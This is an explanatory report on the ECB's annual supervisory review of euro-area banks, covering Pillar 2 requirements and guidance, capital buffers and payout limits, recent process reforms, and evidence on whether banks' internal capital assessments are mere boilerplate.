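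The shipbuilding bank might have to treat all loans that depend on the yards as one exposure, set a limit on the total and report it to the board each quarter. Extra capital would help the bank absorb the losses if a yard closed. The order could prevent some of those losses, because the bank would have to stop making such loans once it reached the limit.

If a bank doesn't comply, the ECB can move from recommendations to binding requirements and then to sanctions, including periodic penalty payments that accumulate until the bank complies.

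The number of measures isn't a good guide to how risky a bank is. Banks with an overall score of 3− received an average of six measures in 2025, while riskier banks received fewer. The ECB explains that the riskiest banks are already under its most intensive supervision, so it concentrates on making them carry out existing orders.

### Results for 2025 and 2026

The ECB published the results of the 2026 cycle on 19 November 2026.

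| | 2025 cycle | 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Banks assessed | 105 | 108 |
| Average overall score | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Banks whose score improved | 19% | 8% |
| Banks whose score worsened | 6% | 7% |
| CET1 requirements and guidance for the following year, % of risk-weighted assets | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Total capital requirements and guidance for the following year, % of risk-weighted assets | 15.6% | 15.7% |
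| Banks with new qualitative measures | 100 | 78 |

The average score in 2025 was 2.5, slightly better than 2.6 in 2024 and the best since 2016. No bank scored 1, and about a quarter scored 3 or worse. Among the banks the ECB assessed in both 2024 and 2025, none moved by more than one of the eight grades. Most of the improvement came from weaker banks. Of the banks graded 3− in 2024, 71% rose to 3, while a fifth of those graded 2 slipped to 2−.

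It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from supervision. Higher interest rates had made banks very profitable, and profitable banks score better. The ECB credits regulation, better risk management, supervision and government support during recent shocks.

Some scores improved less than others. Governance remained below average, and supervisors still doubted the quality of banks' capital plans and the reliability of their projections, both of which are central to the ICAAP. Scores for interest rate risk and the related credit spread risk changed more often than any others. The ECB attributes this partly to changing interest rates and a revised method, and partly to a campaign of on-site inspections. Supervisors evidently learned things from the inspections that they hadn't learned from banks' documents.

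The P2R averaged about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets in the 2025 cycle. For the shipbuilding bank, that would be €735 million. If its total requirements and guidance matched the average of 15.6%, it would need about €5.5 billion of capital, less than the €7 billion it has.

The ECB also includes amounts in the P2R for particular weaknesses. In 2025 it did so for six banks that had made too little progress in managing loans to heavily indebted companies, and for nine that had set aside too little for troubled loans. The amounts were small. Those for the first group averaged 16 basis points, or €56 million for a bank the size of the example. An amount that size is unlikely to worry the shareholders of a bank with €7 billion of capital, although they may dislike the publicity.

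The ECB (2026) announced that it would keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. The CET1 figure is 11.3%, according to trend's *EZB* (2026), a news agency report in an Austrian business magazine. This combines the 4.5% minimum, the CET1 part of the P2R, the guidance and various required buffers. The ECB also set binding leverage requirements for 14 banks, the same number as a year earlier.

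The number of new qualitative measures changed much more, falling by about half. A third of the new measures concerned credit risk and 24% concerned governance, where the ECB criticised the effectiveness of boards and the quality of the risk data they receive.

il Giornale's *Bce, promosse le banche Ue. Le italiane in prima fila* (2026) reports that every bank already had more capital than the new requirements call for. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, needs a CET1 ratio of 10.01% in 2027 and had 13.1% in June. Another Italian bank, Credem, boasted that its P2R of 1.4% was the lowest in Italy. Banks evidently treat the published add-on as a kind of grade, which gives them a reason to want a low one even when they have capital to spare.

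### The reform of the process

By the early 2020s the review had become slow and overloaded. Banks received their final decisions around mid-December, a few weeks before the requirements took effect. Supervisors issued about 700 new qualitative measures in the 2021 cycle, and unresolved problems piled up because each one took so much work to follow up. In 2022 the ECB asked outside experts to assess the process, and they reported in April 2023. The ECB decided on reforms in 2024 and planned to complete them in 2026. In Forvis Mazars' *European Central Bank (ECB) interview*, an ECB supervisor said one of the main goals was to cut the review from a year to nine months at most.

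In 2023, the ECB introduced a multi-year assessment. The team carries out a core assessment of all four elements every year and covers the rest in modules over several years, so it no longer examines every risk in depth each year. The team for the shipbuilding bank might study its company lending in depth this year and its computer systems next year. Larger and more complex banks get more frequent reviews.

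Decisions are also shorter, with the main concerns first and the details in annexes. A bank with a stable risk profile and no new requirements now gets a letter instead of a decision. The final result arrives about six weeks earlier, even though the ECB has extended the time for comments from two weeks to four.

The biggest change is in how the ECB follows up on the problems it finds, which it grades from F1 to F4. Since July 2025, a bank has been able to certify for itself that it has fixed an F1 or F2 problem. It must keep the evidence for five years, and supervisors check a sample from time to time. For the more serious F3 and F4 problems, supervisors still review the bank's plan for fixing the problem and check the evidence that it has done so.

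The ECB argues that it should use its limited number of supervisors where the danger is greatest. A team that spends a week checking that a bank has corrected a minor reporting error has less time to examine the bank's lending to the shipyards. Teams can also require a bank to fix a problem as soon as they find it, without waiting for the annual decision, and impose penalties sooner on banks that delay. Banks get more time to plan their capital and spend less on compliance. The International Monetary Fund, which reviewed European supervision in 2025, also recommended focusing more on the largest risks.

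These are good reasons, but the reform also has drawbacks. Under self-certification, supervisors take the bank's word on minor problems, and minor problems can add up. Suppose inspectors find that the shipbuilding bank gets reports on the yards' orders late, values its collateral too rarely and has an unclear limit on loans to suppliers. Each finding might be an F2, but together they could mean that nobody at the bank knows how much it would lose if a yard closed. The sample checks should deter false certificates, but how well they do so depends on how often supervisors make them, which "from time to time" leaves open.

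The multi-year assessment carries a similar danger, because a risk can grow quickly between reviews. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the ECB raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4%. A team that had studied a bank's interest rate risk in 2021 and planned to return to it in 2024 would have missed the entire rise. The annual core assessment is meant to catch such changes, and teams can alter their plans in response, but this works only if somebody notices the change in time.

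The ECB presents the falling number of measures as a sign of better focus. It issued about 700 new ones in 2021 and fewer than 400 in 2025, and the further fall by half implies fewer than 200 in 2026. Banks' improvement can't explain much of the latest fall, since the average score stayed at 2.5. Il Giornale also reports that 92% of the banks had weaknesses in computer security or in managing outside suppliers. But the count leaves out measures that supervisors issue outside the annual cycle, and the ECB now wants them to issue more of those. Fewer measures could mean that supervisors are concentrating on what matters or that they are letting more problems pass. A better test would be whether banks fix serious problems faster than before. The ECB is developing ways to evaluate its own effectiveness and has promised to describe its progress in its annual reports.

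## Binding capital requirements and non-binding capital guidance

An SREP decision sets two capital figures. The Pillar 2 Requirement (P2R) covers risks the bank already runs and is legally binding. The Pillar 2 Guidance (P2G) covers losses the bank might suffer in a severe crisis. It isn't binding, but a bank that doesn't meet it has to explain itself to its supervisor.

### What the two figures cover

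Both are based on the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law that gives bank supervisors most of their powers. Under Article 104a, a supervisor must impose a P2R on a bank that faces risks Pillar 1 leaves out or covers insufficiently. The supervisor decides how much capital the bank needs for its risks and subtracts what Pillar 1 already requires. If the shipbuilding bank needs capital worth 10.1% of its risk-weighted assets, and Pillar 1 requires 8%, its P2R is 2.1%.

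Article 104a also provides for a P2R when a bank's governance or controls fall short of the legal standard and other measures are unlikely to fix them in time. The amount is hard to derive in such cases because nobody can say how much a bank will lose because of a weak board. The extra capital is partly a safety margin and partly a way to put pressure on the directors.

A separate add-on to the leverage ratio requirement addresses excessive borrowing. ING, a Dutch bank, has a 10-basis-point add-on for 2027, on top of the 3% minimum that applies to all banks.

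Article 104b deals with the P2G. Banks must have enough capital to get through a crisis without breaching their requirements, and supervisors check this with stress tests. If a supervisor concludes that a bank's requirements and buffers together are too low for this, the P2G makes up the difference. It must not duplicate what the P2R already covers. For the shipbuilding bank, the P2R might cover the risk of lending so much to one industry, and the P2G the further losses if a recession hit all its borrowers at once.

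### The layers of capital at one bank

AB Artea bankas, a Lithuanian bank called Šiaulių bankas until 2025, announced a P2R of 2.55% and a P2G of 1.75% for 2026.

The bank must meet at least three quarters of its P2R with Tier 1 capital (CET1 plus Additional Tier 1), and at least three quarters of that must be CET1. CET1 must therefore cover at least 56.25% of the P2R, the same share as in Pillar 1, where 4.5 of the 8 percentage points must be CET1. For Artea, this means CET1 of at least 56.25% × 2.55% = 1.43%. A supervisor can require a higher share if the bank's circumstances call for it. The ECB expects banks to meet the P2G entirely with CET1.

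Between the P2R and the P2G come the buffers. Every bank has a capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, all of it CET1. With only that buffer included, Artea's layers look like this:

| Layer | CET1, % of risk-weighted assets | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| P2R, the part that must be CET1 | 1.43 | 5.93 |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.50 | 8.43 |
| P2G | 1.75 | 10.18 |

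A bank's capital counts toward the lowest layer first, then toward each layer above it, and the same euro can't count toward two layers. Because the guidance is the top layer, losses first use up the capital held to meet it.

Real banks also have other buffers, such as the countercyclical buffer, which authorities raise in good times and release in bad ones, and extra buffers for banks whose failure would damage the whole system. In 24matins' *Notification SREP 2026* (2026), a press release from the French bank La Banque Postale, the Pillar 1 minimum, the P2R and the conservation buffer add up to a CET1 requirement of 8.27% for 2027, and other buffers bring the total to 9.50%. Artea's actual thresholds are also higher than those in the table.

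The system has so many layers that even people who work with it find it hard to follow. In December 2025 the ECB proposed merging the buffers into two, only one of which authorities could release in bad times. It wanted to keep the P2G separate, on top of both, according to a Reuters report on Zawya. In the same proposals, the ECB questioned Additional Tier 1, which banks may use for part of the P2R but have rarely used to absorb losses while still in business. It suggested either strengthening these instruments or no longer counting them as capital that keeps a bank going.

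### What happens at 9.5%, 8% and 5.5%

In May, Moody's (2026) described Artea's capital as robust and well above the requirements. The following cases are hypothetical, and they assume that the bank has enough Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 capital to meet the parts of its requirements that do not have to be met with CET1.

At a CET1 ratio of 9.5%, the bank meets all its requirements and its buffer but is 0.68 percentage points short of its guidance. The law imposes no limit on its dividends or bonuses. The ECB will ask why the ratio fell and how the bank plans to raise it, and may watch the bank more closely. If this happens once, in a crisis, the guidance has worked as intended, since the bank was supposed to use that capital to absorb losses. But under Article 104a, repeated failure to meet the guidance is itself a ground for imposing a higher P2R, which would make part of the guidance binding.

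At 8%, the bank has used up some of its conservation buffer, and Article 141 of the directive limits what it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks, new bonuses and interest on Additional Tier 1 bonds. Ordinary salaries and interest on deposits aren't affected. The bank must calculate its maximum distributable amount and report it to the supervisor, and it can't make any of the restricted payments until it has done so. It must also submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, normally within five working days.

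The maximum is a share of recent profits that the bank hasn't yet counted as capital, and the share depends on how much of the buffer is left. The rules divide the buffer into quarters. A quarter of 2.5 is 0.625, which gives Artea these steps:

| CET1 ratio | Share of those profits the bank may pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 8.43% | No automatic limit |
| 7.81% to 8.43% | 60% |
| 7.18% to 7.81% | 40% |
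| 6.56% to 7.18% | 20% |
| 5.93% to 6.56% | None |

With a ratio of 8%, the bank is in the top quarter of its buffer. If it has €50 million of such profits, it may pay out €30 million. Dividends, staff bonuses and payments on Additional Tier 1 bonds must all come out of that €30 million. The bank can't exceed the limit by paying dividends from profits it kept in earlier years. A bank just above the 8.43% threshold, at 8.5% for example, also can't pay a dividend large enough to take it below the threshold.

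Regulators introduced these limits after the financial crisis of 2007–08, in which some banks kept paying large dividends and bonuses while their losses mounted. A bank's directors may well want to maintain the dividend in a bad year, because a cut alarms investors. An automatic rule limits payouts without the supervisor having to argue with the directors, and it takes effect before the bank breaches any binding requirement.

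At 5.5%, the bank is 0.43 percentage points below the level it needs for Pillar 1 and the P2R combined. It is still solvent, and its CET1 is one percentage point above the Pillar 1 minimum. Because of the P2R, it is in breach of a binding requirement and can pay out nothing, whereas otherwise it would only have used up most of its buffer. The ECB can order it to raise capital, stop some of its business or replace its managers. If that doesn't work, the ECB can withdraw its licence or declare that it is failing or likely to fail, after which the authorities responsible for failing banks decide whether to sell it, restructure it or wind it up.

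All these thresholds are higher for a bank without Additional Tier 1 or Tier 2 capital. Artea's total requirement is 8% plus 2.55%, or 10.55%, and the conservation buffer raises this to 13.05%. If Artea had only CET1 capital, the limits on payouts would start at 13.05% instead of 8.43%. A bank's announced CET1 threshold is therefore of little use for judging how safe its dividend is unless one also knows what other capital the bank has.

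### How a stress test leads to guidance

Supervisors usually base the P2G on the stress test that the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for supervisors, has run every two years with the ECB. The scenario covers three years of recession, falling property prices and turmoil in financial markets. Supervisors look at how far the bank's CET1 ratio drops from its starting level to its lowest point, which is four percentage points if it falls from 15% to 11%.

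The ECB then sorts banks into groups by the size of this drop. Each group has a P2G range, and supervisors choose a figure within it that fits the bank. After the 2025 test, BNP Paribas, a large French bank, was in the first group, with a range of 0 to 100 basis points, according to Particle.news' *ECB Sets 2025 SREP Capital Bars*. With ranges, a small difference in the result needn't change the guidance, which makes sense because any three-year scenario is rough.

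The guidance is usually smaller than the drop because the bank can also use its buffers in a crisis. If Artea entered a recession with a CET1 ratio of exactly 10.18%, it could lose 4.25 percentage points, the sum of its guidance and its conservation buffer, and still meet its binding requirements. It would have to cut its dividends as the ratio fell.

Supervisors base the guidance on the net fall in a bank's capital ratio in the stress test, after profits have absorbed some of the losses. The 2025 test showed higher losses than the 2023 test, but banks had become so profitable that their capital fell by less, and the average P2G went down from 1.3% to 1.1% (ECB, 2025). Counting profits is reasonable because they do absorb losses, but it makes the guidance depend on how much a bank would still earn in a recession. Supervisors then ask for less capital after a run of good years, when banks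 could build it up most cheaply.

### How the ECB used to set the P2R

No stress test produces the P2R. Until the 2025 cycle, the ECB set it in four steps, which Buch describes in outline.

1. The bank's overall risk score gave a starting figure for the whole P2R.
2. Supervisors divided that figure among the bank's risks, using the figures in its ICAAP.
3. They checked the amount for each risk against similar banks and their own judgement, and changed it where necessary.
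4. They added the amounts up again to get the final P2R.

Suppose the shipbuilding bank's score pointed to a P2R of 2%, and its ICAAP attributed half of its extra capital needs to interest rate risk and a tenth to the concentration of its lending. The team would have started with 1% for interest rates and 0.2% for concentration. A supervisor who knew the region would have found 0.2% far too low, but the team would have had to argue against the bank's breakdown before replacing it.

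This procedure was roundabout. The supervisors started with a total, broke it into parts using the bank's own figures, corrected the parts and added them back up. A bank that asked why its P2R was 2% might have struggled to get a clear answer, because the supervisors had arrived at the total before they had most of the reasons for it.

### An add-on for each risk

Since the 2026 cycle, ECB supervisors have scored each risk separately, chosen an add-on for it from a range that depends on the score, and added up the add-ons. They can then adjust the total. According to KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises banks on supervision, a score of 2 for one element allows an add-on of 10 to 25 basis points.

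The shipbuilding bank has €35 billion of risk-weighted assets, so a score of 2 for interest rate risk would mean between €35 million and €87.5 million of capital. A team that doubted the bank's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there might choose 20 basis points, or €70 million. It would do the same for the other risks. It might then raise the total because, if a shipyard closed, loans would default just as laid-off workers withdrew their savings. Separate scores for credit and funding could leave out this connection.

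Buch gives several reasons for the change. The method has fewer steps, and banks should find it easier to see which risks drive their P2R and what they could do about them. Supervisors can raise the P2R more directly when a bank fails to fix weak controls promptly and other measures haven't worked. They also have more room for judgement when risks are changing too fast for past data to be a good guide. Buch also wants to avoid counting risks twice.

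The ranges leave supervisors plenty of discretion. If a bank had six risks, each scored 2, and the range KPMG reports applied to all of them, the sum could be anything from 60 to 150 basis points. For the shipbuilding bank, that is €210 million to €525 million, before any adjustment of the total. A separate team at the ECB compares decisions across banks to keep the differences fair.

KPMG finds that supervisors tend to favour banks with steady sources of income, a record of completing reforms and a willingness to address the causes of problems that supervisors point out. Banks that aggressively dispute findings get less sympathy. KPMG also finds that a poor impression hurts a bank more than a good one helps it, partly because the ECB's manuals give supervisors more room to worsen a score than to improve it. KPMG sells advice on dealing with supervisors, so it has some incentive to make their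 impressions sound important. But how a bank responds to criticism is relevant evidence about how it is run, as long as supervisors can tell whether a bank that disputes a finding is right or just stubborn.

Deloitte's *Unpicking the ECB's new methodology for setting Pillar 2 Requirements* notes that the ECB chose not to copy the British approach, which estimates the capital needed for each risk more directly. In the ECB's method, the amount for a risk still depends on that risk's score, so nobody has to estimate how much the bank could lose.

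Deloitte also warns that banks could be penalised twice for the same failing. A bank that can't produce reliable data on its own risks, for instance, might face periodic penalty payments until it improves and also a higher P2R because its score has worsened. The ECB may intend this, but the two measures have different purposes. The payments are supposed to make the bank fix the problem, while the extra capital protects depositors and other creditors until it does.

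### The end of the ICAAP's direct role

Supervisors no longer use the bank's own figures to divide up the P2R. They still assess the quality of the ICAAP, and this assessment affects the scores for the business model, governance and risk management. So a careless ICAAP can still raise a bank's P2R, but a low estimate of a particular risk no longer directly affects the amount for that risk.

There is a good case for this. When the figures helped determine the P2R, a bank had a reason to adjust them in its favor. The ECB also wanted to treat similar banks alike, but it had to use figures that each bank calculated with its own method, list of risks and confidence level. Once the figures have no direct effect on the requirement, a bank risks less by being candid, and supervisors can concentrate on whether it understands its risks.

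Deloitte worries about the opposite effect. In its experience, some banks have treated the ICAAP as a regulatory chore, and the link to the P2R gave them a financial reason to take it seriously. Without that link, these banks might produce an ICAAP that is just "good enough" to avoid a worse score. Deloitte advises against this, pointing out that supervisors' expectations haven't fallen and that many banks are still under orders to improve their ICAAPs or capital plans.

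Which effect is stronger will depend on how well supervisors can tell a good ICAAP from one that only looks good. This was already difficult when banks' figures directly affected the capital requirement, but a supervisor who had to decide whether 0.2% was enough for shipbuilding loans had to engage with the bank's reasoning about those loans. A supervisor who only grades the process could more easily settle for checking that the bank has listed its risks, validated its models and obtained the board's signature. The ECB's reform also matters for proposals to oversee other industries using firms' own estimates of risk, because the ECB had reviewed such estimates for a decade, with far better data than most industries have, and still decided to set the capital requirement without using them directly.

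The change may also make it harder for banks to plan. Deloitte points out that a bank needs to forecast its P2R over several years, including in bad scenarios, and that this becomes more difficult if the figure depends less on the bank's own calculations. The difficulty depends largely on whether the ECB tells each bank how much of its P2R is due to each risk. Buch promises only "information on the main risk drivers" alongside the total.

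### How little the P2R changes

Despite this effort, the P2R changes little from year to year. KPMG calculates that the average annual change since 2020 has been less than 5 basis points. For 2026, 52 banks, about half of those the ECB supervises, kept the same P2R as in 2025. Since 2020, a bank's P2R has changed by 50 basis points or more only 12 times, and by 75 or more three times. With well over 100 banks each receiving a new figure every year, those 12 changes are about 2% of all the figures set.

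One of the 12 came from Artea, which announced that its P2R would rise by 0.51 percentage points to 2.56% in 2025 (The Manila Times, 2024). A year later the requirement fell by 0.01 percentage points. The P2R of ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, rose from 2.25% to 2.60% for 2026, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages, on which borrowers pay only interest until the whole loan falls due. Such mortgages have been common in the Netherlands for decades, so the increase probably reflects a change in the supervisors' view of them more than a change in the bank.

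The largest shift in the CET1 that banks need for the P2R came from a change in EU law, not in their risks. Since 2021, banks have been able to meet part of the P2R with Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 capital. This lowered the CET1 part from 1.8% to 1.0% of risk-weighted assets on average, according to Buch.

The new method has changed banks' requirements little so far. The CET1 part of the P2R averaged 1.2% for 2026, according to the ECB (2025), and il Giornale gives the same figure for 2027, the first year under the new method. UniCredit's P2R stayed at 2% and ING's at 1.7%. The Italian bank Banco BPM stayed at 2.25%, according to Radiocor's news agency report *Banco Bpm*. NLB, a Slovenian bank, went from 2.10% to 2.07%. Buch had said she didn't expect abrupt changes, and the ECB spent 2025 testing the method internally.

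Some of this stability is reasonable. Banks don't change much from year to year, and they need to know roughly how much capital they will need before they decide on dividends and new lending. Three quarters of banks also kept the same overall score in 2025. But the years since 2020 included a pandemic, a war in Europe and a steep rise in interest rates, which is the kind of risk Pillar 1 leaves out. It would be surprising if these events had changed the needs of so few banks by half a percentage point or more. High profits may have offset the new risks at many banks. Or supervisors may start from last year's figure and change it only when they have a strong reason. The new method could encourage this, since a team can often choose points within the ranges that add up to the old total.

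A bank's P2R can grow in euros even when the percentage stays the same. The latest Basel reforms include an output floor, which limits how far banks can lower their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. If the floor raised the shipbuilding bank's risk-weighted assets by 10%, to €38.5 billion, a P2R of 2.1% would grow from €735 million to about €809 million, even though the bank had made no new loans. The EBA wants supervisors to offset such increases by reducing any add-ons they had imposed for faulty models. Deloitte suspects that these decisions may affect the size of add-ons more than the ECB's new method does.

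## Internal assessments written to satisfy the supervisor

The ICAAP no longer feeds directly into the P2R, so its value depends mostly on whether the bank's own managers use it. Boilerplate is text or figures that a bank produces to satisfy its supervisor and that don't affect how managers run the bank. Even a sophisticated model may be boilerplate if nobody outside the risk department ever opens it, while a crude model that managers rely on every day is not.

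### Four tests

The shipbuilding bank can show what to look for.

1. **Would the text fit another bank?** "The bank monitors concentrations through an appropriate system of limits" would fit any bank. A paragraph that names the yards, the amount lent to firms that depend on them and the likely loss if the largest one closed would fit only this bank.
2. **Does the result ever change a limit, a price or a plan?** If the ICAAP shows that shipbuilding loans need twice as much capital as managers thought, the bank should lend less to shipbuilders or charge them more.
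3. **Does the bank's figure always land just under the regulatory one?** Suppose supervisors require capital of 10.1% of risk-weighted assets, and the bank calculates a need of 10.0% year after year, even as its business changes. It probably started from the answer.
4. **Do the scenarios ever threaten the bank?** A mild recession that leaves the yards open says little about whether this bank could survive a bad year.

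The test of use comes straight from paragraph 33 of SRP20 in the Basel Committee's rules. Paragraph 35 supports the test of scenarios, since it covers whether the bank has provided for unexpected events under a wide range of conditions.

An honest bank can fail any one of these tests. Two mortgage lenders in the same country may face the same risks and describe them in similar words. A bank well within its limits may have no reason to change them, and a very safe bank may survive every plausible crisis. These explanations are less convincing when a bank fails several tests for years.

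### The evidence from 37 banks

The most detailed published evidence comes from the ECB (2020), which analysed the ICAAP documents that 37 significant banks submitted in April 2019. The sample covered every country under European banking supervision and included all the global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. Staff from the ECB and national authorities filled in a questionnaire about each bank, and the joint supervisory teams checked the main results.

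The questionnaire came close to testing for interchangeable text. If a bank only used a keyword or copied a passage from the ECB's guide, the assessors recorded that it had "mentioned" the subject but not "elaborated" on it. Fifteen banks elaborated on the economic perspective, which the ECB had been asking for since January 2016, and 19 only mentioned it. About half of the banks counted Additional Tier 1 as capital in their own calculations, and only one in ten of those gave a justification. But the "mentioned" category covers both copied text and text that is merely thin, and the assessors didn't compare one bank's wording with another's, so these figures don't show how many ICAAPs would still make sense under a different bank's name.

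The results on use are more direct. The assessors recorded what banks did with the economic perspective:

| Use | Banks that explained how | Banks that only mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring capital adequacy | 27 | 4 |
| Allocating capital | 20 | 11 |
| Strategic planning | 17 | 11 |
| Policies for single business decisions | 11 | 7 |
| Strategic decisions | 8 | 10 |
| Variable pay | 7 | 5 |
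| Pricing products | 6 | 9 |

Most banks used the results to monitor their capital. Far fewer explained how the results affected prices or bonuses, where a change would have cost a customer or a manager money. Only about a third of the banks in the ECB's sample regularly reported risk-adjusted returns such as RAROC to their boards. Almost all banks had limits, but about a fifth had nothing more detailed than a limit on overall capital adequacy. With only that limit, the shipbuilding bank could keep lending to the yards until the whole bank ran short of capital.

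There is less evidence that banks aim for a convenient total. The ECB compared internal figures with Pillar 1 requirements at more than 100 banks, using end-2018 data. The median internal figure was 122% of the Pillar 1 requirement, and the average excluding outliers was 127%. On average, Pillar 1 took up 41% of banks' capital, and Pillar 1 and the P2R together took up 52%, which implies that the binding total was also roughly 127% of Pillar 1.

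The averages match, as one would expect if banks worked backwards from their requirements, but individual banks varied widely. By their own calculations, their risks took up anywhere from about 8% to 100% of their internal capital. Some estimated that they needed two or three times the Pillar 1 requirement, while the global systemically important banks' estimates averaged 11% below it. The data also cover only a single date, so they can't show whether a particular bank's estimate stays at the same level relative to its requirement every year.

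Almost half of the 37 banks used the regulatory figure unchanged as their own for at least one risk, which is a clearer sign of boilerplate. This defeats the purpose of an internal assessment, at least for that risk. A high internal figure isn't necessarily carefully calculated, either. When supervisory teams examined banks' risk calculations more closely in 2019, they found material deficiencies in half of them.

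Banks' scenarios were usually milder than the official ones. In the worst scenario that each bank chose for itself, its CET1 ratio fell by 3.3 percentage points on average. In the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test, the same banks' ratios fell by 4.8 points. Only one bank in ten had a harsher internal result. The internal results should have been harsher, because a bank's own scenarios are supposed to target its weak points. In one extreme case, a bank's capital ratio was higher after the simulated crisis than before it. The ECB suggests that banks' scenarios were too mild or missed their main vulnerabilities, or that banks translated them badly into capital losses.

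Some of the results were still alarming. A third of the banks fell below their own management buffers in at least one scenario, but only a few identified even possible responses. In the economic perspective, stressed risks at several banks came close to or exceeded the bank's internal capital, yet no bank's documents recorded any action in response.

The assessors based all of this on documents, which they assumed to be accurate. A bank might use its ICAAP to price loans without writing that down, or describe a procedure that its staff ignore. The ECB considers data quality an area where practice is especially likely to fall short of the documents. When its inspectors examined banks' regulatory models for credit risk, they found data problems at every bank they investigated.

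### What other reviews found

Criticism of ICAAPs began soon after firms were required to write them. Mondaq's *Need a hand with your ICAAP* describes problems that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, noticed in the first ones it received. Some firms had calculated a total below their Pillar 1 requirement, some hadn't projected their plans for the recommended three to five years, and some boards hadn't signed. In *Pillar 1 & 2*, the Guernsey Financial Services Commission (GFSC) raised a concern closer to boilerplate. It asked whether a banking group's ICAAP was a suitable template for its Guernsey subsidiary, and whether a British property crash would affect the island's housing market to the same extent. It had also seen several stress tests that weren't severe enough.

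After the 2016 reviews, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to the banks that improvements were necessary "across banks" (Nouy, 2017, *Multi-year plan on SSM Guides on ICAAP and ILAAP*). In the attached principles, the ECB called the ICAAP "above all, an internal process" and asked banks to use its results in decisions and in setting variable pay. Two years later, seven of the 37 banks could explain how they used the results in setting variable pay.

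Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has had similar trouble with the investment firms it supervises. Its *CRD IV Pillar 2 Summary and Stress Testing Observations* (2016) told firms that an ICAAP "is not a document produced annually". Investment firms now write a comparable assessment called the ICARA. National Law Review's *The UK's FCA Reports on a Multi-firm Review of Investment Firms* describes firms that used group models inappropriately to estimate operational risk and oversaw the modelling poorly. According to PwC's *FCA identifies further IFPR failings*, some firms hadn't acted on earlier feedback.

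These are mostly impressions. The supervisors had read the files and talked to the firms, so their views carry some weight, but they refer to "some firms" or "several cases" without giving a count. Many of their complaints are also about errors and omissions. A total below Pillar 1 may be wrong, but a firm would be unlikely to report one if its only aim were to please the supervisor.

More recent evidence has the same problem. The ECB (2024) reported that its orders to banks still dealt largely with credit risk management, governance and capital planning, and were meant to secure "overdue action" on long-standing findings. Supervisors order a bank to improve its capital planning because they find it weak, so we can't tell from these orders whether the bank's managers use that planning.

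### The case that ICAAPs do affect decisions

Firms give a much more favorable account. In a survey of British insurers reported by Insurance Journal (2006), 65% of firms said they used their capital assessment, the insurers' counterpart of the ICAAP, for fundamental business decisions, and 95% said they used it for day-to-day management decisions. The assessment took an average of one person-year of work, which would be a lot of effort if nobody used the result. But a firm has little reason to admit that it ignores an assessment its supervisor requires, and "use" can mean anything from refusing a loan to citing a figure in a meeting.

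The ECB also found progress. By 2019 nearly all banks used severe confidence levels, such as 99.9%, in their models. A three-year horizon had become standard in stress tests, whereas in 2015 a third of banks had looked only one year ahead. The ECB wanted banks to assess whether they could stay in business, and far fewer still assessed instead whether they could repay creditors after failing. The ECB's expectations probably contributed a good deal to these changes, since banks moved in the direction it had asked for.

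However, a supervisor can easily verify all three improvements from a document, for example by looking up the confidence level or counting the years in a scenario. Banks improved less on severity, which is harder to judge. The average loss in their worst scenarios rose from 3.0 percentage points in 2015 to 3.3 in 2019. A bank that wanted only to satisfy its supervisor would probably have improved in much the same way.

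Some banks went further. One reassessed every quarter which risks were material, including those it had previously dismissed. Another showed its board how each economic risk would affect its regulatory capital under each scenario. The ECB also praised capital adequacy statements in which a bank described the weaknesses of its own ICAAP, how they might affect its conclusions and when it would fix them. A bank that only wanted an easy review would probably not volunteer such things.

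Even an assessment written only to satisfy the supervisor can be useful. If the shipbuilding bank's directors sign a statement that the bank could survive the closure of the largest yard, they can't later claim that nobody raised the possibility. An inspector can also check the statement against the loan files, including the number of borrowers, the value of the collateral and the date of the last valuation. Without the document, the inspector would first have to work out what the bank believed.

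This argument depends on the directors signing. All 37 banks produced a capital adequacy statement, but the full board had signed it at only one in three, and nobody had signed it at one in four. At several others, the signatures seemed to cover only a sentence or a short paragraph.

The evidence indicates that in 2019 most large euro-area banks used the ICAAP to monitor and allocate capital, but few could show that it affected prices or pay, and the banks' stress tests rarely led to action. "Mainly boilerplate" is therefore too strong as a description of ICAAPs in general. No repeat of the exercise has been published, though the ECB still referred banks to its 2020 conclusions in July 2026.

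### Why banks write this way

A bank gains from a low estimate of the capital it needs. For the shipbuilding bank, with €35 billion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of capital is €350 million that it could otherwise lend or pay out to shareholders. But an estimate below the Pillar 1 requirement invites questions from the supervisor, as the FSA's complaint shows. The bank is therefore most comfortable with an estimate above that requirement and no higher than the capital it already has to hold.

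Supervisors can check completeness much more easily than usefulness. The ECB (2026) asks each bank to confirm that its documents are complete and to supply an index linking every required item to a document, with an explanation for any item it leaves out. This is sensible when a team has to find one assumption in a large bundle of files. But anyone can spot a gap in an index, while it takes an expert to recognise that a paragraph on concentration risk lacks substance, so the bank's staff will soon learn that omissions cause more trouble than empty paragraphs.

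The capital adequacy statements of 2019 show the effect. The ECB wanted them to be clear and concise, but they averaged 22 pages, and almost half were 25 pages or longer. Despite this length, over half of the banks didn't elaborate on the main weaknesses of their ICAAPs. The ECB's own study had a similar bias. Its assessors recorded whether a bank had elaborated on a subject, but their remit didn't include judging whether the explanation was convincing.

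Consultants write or review many of these documents. Ocorian's *FCA issues feedback on first batch of ICARAs* advertises a team that has helped more than 300 firms prepare their assessments. Katalysys' *Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* offers similar help to small and medium-sized banks and mentions a significant number of completed ICAAPs. A small bank may have nobody who can build a credit model, so outside help can improve its assessment. But a consultant with hundreds of clients has a strong incentive to reuse text, and the bank's managers learn less from an assessment they didn't make. Larger banks can have the same problem with vendor models. A quarter of the banks in the ECB's sample used them, and not all of those banks showed that they had adapted the models to their own use.

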